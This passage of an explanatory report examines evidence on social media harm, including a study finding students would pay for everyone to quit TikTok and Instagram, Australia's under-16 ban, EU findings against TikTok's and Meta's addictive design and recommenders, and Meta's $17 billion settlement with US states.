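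The researchers gave the students a reason to answer honestly. A computer chose a sum to offer, and a student picked for the study would get that sum only if it was higher than the lowest amount she had said she would accept. Asking for more couldn't raise the payment, because the computer set it, but it could make her miss a deal she would have liked. For example, if she would really accept $40 but asked for $100, and the computer offered $70, she would get nothing.

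The students first put a price on leaving by themselves. They then considered leaving when the researchers had also asked the other participating students at their university to leave in exchange for money. Finally, they put a price on all the participating students at their university leaving, including themselves.

| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | needs $55 | needs $47 |
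| The student, after others have been asked too | needs $39 | needs $37 |
| All participating students together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The average user wanted $55 to leave TikTok while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. By their own valuation, about 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would be better off if nobody had the app.

It is consistent for the average user to keep using TikTok while preferring that no student had it. If a month in which no student has TikTok is valued at zero, a month of using it while everyone else does is worth −$24 to her. Leaving alone would make her $55 worse off, at −$79, so she stays. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

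People who don't use the apps provide a rough check, because they are already left out. In an earlier version of the study, summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute, non-users would have paid $67 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for others to leave Instagram. The same subtraction for Instagram users gives $53, so Instagram users and non-users put broadly similar prices on being left out.

People can be caught in the trap even if they have self-control, whereas *Digital Addiction* measured overuse that comes from a lack of it. A person could use TikTok for as long as she planned and still wish it didn't exist. A time limit on her phone wouldn't help, because her problem is that her friends use TikTok. When the researchers asked users why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

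Some students might have been expressing a general dislike of technology companies or of people staring at their phones. To check, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, and students wanted money for everyone to give those up. The check doesn't rule out that some students enjoy TikTok but would pay to remove it because they think it is bad for their classmates.

The sample is another limitation. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may like the apps more. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The students also had to imagine a mass departure that might never happen, and on average they gave the Instagram one about a 45% chance. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the app, so doubt about the plan doesn't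 seem to have produced the result.

Deactivation trials can't detect harm that goes away only when people quit together, because each participant leaves while their friends stay. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) distinguishes the effect of one person quitting from the effect of everyone quitting. If being left out makes people unhappy, a whole school that gave up Instagram together might benefit by more than the 0.04 standard deviations found when individuals quit.

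### Australia's under-16 rule

Since December 2025, Australian law has required platforms including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. This could have provided a test of what happens when a whole age group leaves at once.

Researchers led by the University of Newcastle in Australia surveyed 408 people aged 12 to 17 before the country's social media ban for under-16s took effect and three months afterwards. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Some used fake accounts or other people's accounts. Daily use stayed about the same among those aged 12 and 13, and fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15.

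A study by eSafety, the Australian internet regulator, found a similar pattern. The share of children with accounts fell from 52% to 42%, but more than eight in ten were still using social media, according to Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). Children who lose their accounts can still watch YouTube, for example, because it doesn't require one.

Australian children's use has changed so little that early figures on their wellbeing can't show whether leaving social media helps. If the ten in every 100 children who lost their accounts really did leave, and each gained 0.11 standard deviations, as young women did when they left Instagram, the average across all children would rise by only 0.011 standard deviations. To detect that reliably, researchers would have to survey about 130,000 children before the law and another 130,000 after it, and even then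 something else might have affected wellbeing in the meantime.

Comparing schools might work better. If enforcement improves unevenly, some year groups will lose most of their accounts while others keep theirs, and researchers could track mood in both. They would have to check that the groups had been similar beforehand, since pupils at schools where children obey the rule may also have stricter parents and earlier bedtimes.

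## The European findings on TikTok and Meta's settlement with US states

Australia's law aims to keep children off social media but does not regulate the feeds. The European Commission and most US states have instead challenged how the apps work, including how they choose videos. In 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, and Meta agreed to limit teenagers' daily use in a settlement worth up to $17.1 billion.

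### Companies that must assess their own risks

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the serious risks their services create, including those from the design of their recommender systems. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, which can include changing the recommender. The law firm Slaughter and May calls this "self-incrimination", because a company has to explain why its product is dangerous and then let the Commission judge whether it has done enough.

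A company can produce such an assessment and still measure the wrong thing. Isola (2026) examined TikTok's 2025 risk report in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* In the report, TikTok accepts that repeated exposure to similar videos may harm people even if each video follows its rules. It rated the group of risks that includes this one as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. To support the lower rating, it cited removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against repetition, which it calls dispersion, spaces out videos that break no rules. If a girl sees 40 permitted dieting videos in an evening, TikTok could remove twice as many banned videos without changing what she sees.

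### Endless scrolling and night-time use

The European Commission announced its preliminary findings on TikTok's design on 6 February 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender as addictive features. The Commission argues that a constant supply of new videos feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive use.

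It accuses TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. According to the Massachusetts complaint, TikTok had measured both among American teenagers. Tracking how often people open the app is sensible, since extra visits accounted for nearly all the growth among the Post's light users. But viewing records identify addiction poorly, so a proper assessment would also require asking people about loss of control.

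The Commission also considers TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss and thinks its parental controls require too much time and skill from parents. When TikTok tested its 60-minute reminder, teenagers' use barely fell, which supports the first criticism. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, adapt its recommender, and introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night.

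TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform", according to the Irish news site The Journal. In Lexology's *TikTok to challenge categorically false DSA addictive design findings*, the lawyer Edward Taelman suggests that the Commission is in effect telling TikTok to design a less "attractive" app. Users would lose out if they enjoy the extra time they spend on the app. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, an app can also become harder to leave without becoming more enjoyable.

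On 10 July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented".

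A Meta spokesperson, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *European Commission issues preliminary finding* (2026), said the findings didn't accurately reflect "the significant steps we've taken to protect teens". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis contestable and suggests that the decision makes more sense as strategy and symbolism.

### Viewing time against stated wishes

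In November the European Commission turned to TikTok's recommender. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how TikTok recommends more of whatever a person interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

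Investigators, advised by specialists in mental health and system design, examined some 20,000 videos. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day", because they were concerned about harm from repetition. They concluded that dispersion doesn't work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also makes it hard for outside researchers to check the results.

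Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the "not interested" button is weak because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of people's "choice to see less of certain content". This fits the Post's finding that mental health videos are hard to get rid of. A skip is ambiguous, so TikTok has some reason to discount it, but a tap on "not interested" is much clearer.

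The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how its platform works.

TikTok may already have the data to show whether its safeguards reduce repetition. According to a Bloomberg report recounted by Martin, an internal review found that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that didn't receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16. He had been watching a succession of videos about sadness and suicide. It isn't known whether the changes would have helped him. If TikTok chose the control group at random, it could measure how much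 the changes reduced repetition by comparing that group's feeds with other users' feeds.

TikTok can now inspect the Commission's evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and Meta faces the same maximum. The February findings against TikTok were also still preliminary in early November. The dispute could end without a fine. In December 2025, a separate case about advertising ended that way when the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok.

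### A verdict about one child

The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether Meta and YouTube had harmed a particular person. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that the jury found against both on 25 March, a day after a separate verdict in New Mexico. The Los Angeles award was $6 million. Meta appealed in July, AP (2026) reported.

In California, someone suing over an injury ordinarily has to show that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in causing it, though it needn't be the only cause. Studies of large groups can help with this question but rarely settle it. One example is the British study in which the heaviest users among the girls were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as the lightest.

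If social media caused that whole difference, then of every 265 depressed girls in the heavy group, 100 would have been depressed anyway and 165 (62%) would be depressed because of social media. Social media would then be the more likely explanation for any one girl's depression. If it caused only half of the difference, the share would be 31%, and any one girl would more likely have been depressed anyway.

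A jury can also examine one child's history, which might show that she was already depressed when she opened her account or that she started sleeping badly soon afterwards. A verdict against a company is compatible with the very small average effects in deactivation trials, because a few people could be seriously harmed even when the average effect is small. But such a verdict doesn't establish that Instagram or YouTube harms most of the children who use it.

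### The states' settlement with Meta

The states that took Meta to trial in Oakland on 18 August had a different case to prove. Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* describes the central question as whether Meta had hidden or downplayed harm to minors. A state can generally win a deception claim by showing that a company misled the public about a risk, without proving that the product made any particular child ill.

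The Commission has to show that a company failed to assess or reduce a risk properly, and it doesn't have to identify an injured child either. Of these cases, only the Los Angeles one required a finding that an app had injured somebody, and none required proof that a recommender turns light users into heavy ones.

Meta settled on 26 August, before the jury in Oakland reached a verdict, and admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A federal judge approved the deal the same day, though Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* counts only 29 states in the agreement before her, perhaps because other states had sued in their own courts.

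Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) sets out the changes for under-18s in the participating states. Teenagers get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, and only a parent can lift the limit. Both apps are unavailable from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent changes the setting. Prompts appear after every 15 minutes of continuous use and when the day's total reaches 60 and 90 minutes. Meta will mute most notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. None of the time restrictions apply to private messages. Most terms last ten years.

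The limits depend on Meta knowing who is under 18. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta has a year to start distinguishing children under 13, teenagers and adults to a set standard of accuracy. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. However, Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that works on platform safety, expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents and researchers won't see whether the limits work.

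About $5 billion of the total depends on Meta's competitors accepting similar limits and payments. If they do, Meta would also have to tighten its own daily limit and lengthen the night-time block. Meta argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. This argument is self-serving, but the deactivation trial supports it, since people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps.

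TikTok has since accepted similar terms for teenagers in Alabama. Huamani (2026), in *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*, reports that the company agreed in September to a two-hour limit, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and the same schedule of pauses.

TikTok's internal figures, quoted in the Massachusetts complaint, suggest that a two-hour daily limit would lower teenagers' average use by at least 12 minutes a day if nobody could get round it. That is about 11% of the 108.7 minutes that teenagers averaged in TikTok's test of the reminder. The estimate counts only the 10% of teenagers who averaged more than four hours a day, who would each lose at least two hours. The 24% who averaged between two and four hours would lose time as well. But a teenager who went from 32 to 71 minutes a day, as the Post's light users did, would never reach the limit and would see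 only the prompts.

### Are these rules about design or speech?

A feed consists of other people's posts, so a rule about how to arrange them can also regulate speech. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) that lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions as "product design defects". In his view, this gets round Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

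Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta’s $17 Billion Deal*, objects that the settlement is "jawboning", meaning that the states pressed Meta to accept restrictions on speech that they couldn't have imposed directly. For example, Meta agreed to hide like counts from teenagers by default, although a federal appeals court had preliminarily blocked a similar requirement in a California law. He also worries that checking everyone's age will make it harder for adults to use the apps anonymously.

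Defenders of the deal reply that Meta agreed to it. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, that Meta's consent largely closes the constitutional questions about the settlement, though she has concerns about its terms. Kosseff doubts that the agreement was truly voluntary, because Meta had warned that it could face liability of up to $1.4 trillion. He also argues that Meta can't waive its users' rights. Consent may well make the deal hard to undo, but it doesn't show that a legislature could impose the same terms on a company that refused. Court rulings on similar state laws have so far been mixed.

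Some of the terms, such as a two-hour limit, are easier to defend because they apply whatever a post contains. The settlement's requirement to reduce teenagers' exposure to gambling and "risky stunts" depends on a post's subject, so it is much closer to a rule about speech. Even a neutral rule can block too much, because a teenager who has used up her two hours can't read the news on Instagram.

Changes to ranking are harder to classify. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to include in a feed and how to arrange it. But it left open whether the protection covers algorithms that respond solely to users' behaviour. A feed that shows people more of whatever they watched longest expresses less of an editorial view than one that lowers the ranking of misinformation, which is a reason to protect it less.

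Masnick also objects that the cases claim more than the science supports. He quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, who thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people but not for the vast majority of users. But Nesi argues that reserving the word for people with serious impairment strengthens the case against the companies, because calling everyone an addict shifts attention from design to individual diagnosis.

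Regulators don't need a diagnosis of addiction to justify a rule about design. They have a reason to act if an app keeps children awake, for example. The campaign group EDRi likewise welcomed the February findings as a sign that engagement-driven design can be a systemic risk in itself. But each rule needs evidence that it will help. Researchers have tested autoplay on Netflix but haven't isolated the effect of infinite scroll, so the Commission could ask TikTok to run an experiment before requiring a change for all users.

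### Which changes affect the ranking?

The Commission has asked for changes to how the recommenders rank videos. Meta's settlement mostly limits time and changes the interface.

| Change | Commission's position | Meta's settlement | What it alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use of viewing time to recommend videos | Wants it from TikTok | Not included | Ranking |
| Less engagement-oriented recommender | Wants it from Meta | Not included | Ranking |
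| Non-personalised feed | The DSA already requires one as an option | Optional for teenagers; parents can require it | Ranking, for those who switch |
| Daily limit and night-time block | Wants effective breaks | Two hours; midnight to 6 a.m. | Time |
| Autoplay | Wants it off by default on Meta's apps | Teenagers can turn it off; parents can require this | Interface |
| Infinite scroll | Wants it disabled | Not included | Interface |
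| Notifications | Lists them as addictive | Mostly muted in school hours | Interface |

The optional feed is the only part of the settlement that directly changes the ranking, and few teenagers are likely to choose it. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that few users change default settings, and that the requirement covers only the home feed. If 5% of teenagers switched and this cut their use of the apps by a quarter, average use would fall by only about 1%. Rosenblat would have preferred to let people build a feed from topics and accounts they choose.

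Removing viewing time from TikTok's ranking would affect everyone. In an invented example, a woman recovering from an eating disorder keeps watching weight-loss videos to the end but often taps "not interested" afterwards. Each video's score is 0.01 for each second she is expected to watch, plus the chance that she likes it, minus the chance that she taps "not interested".

| Video | Expected viewing | Chance of a like | Chance of "not interested" | Score with viewing time | Score without it |
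|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | 30 seconds | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 + 0.02 − 0.10 = 0.22 | −0.08 |
| Hiking | 12 seconds | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 + 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.16 | 0.04 |

Without viewing time, the hiking video comes first. Doubling the penalty for "not interested" would also put it first, by 0.15 to 0.12, and TikTok could argue that this change is more proportionate. But doubling the penalty would not help people who never tap the button. Removing viewing time would make their feeds less personal unless they started using the controls, because TikTok would no longer learn from their skips.

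Banning one signal also doesn't necessarily change the company's goal. If Kuaishou dropped the viewing terms from its formula, for example, its program could still adjust the other weights to bring people back sooner. To stop this, a regulator would have to look at what the company trains and tests its system to achieve, as well as at the terms in the formula.

The EU's proposed KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September, could have the same gap. *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Act's best-known provision is a minimum age of 15 for opening an account, and that the Act needs the support of the European Parliament and member states to become law. It would also forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Depending on the final wording, a platform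 might comply by adding one survey question with a tiny weight. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) notes that the Commission's 2025 guidelines under the DSA already cover adapting recommenders to protect minors.

Even if a platform gave survey answers a large weight in its ranking, heavy use might not fall, because ranking by such answers can improve retention. A feed that followed children's stated wishes could show them fewer distressing videos and still bring them back more often.
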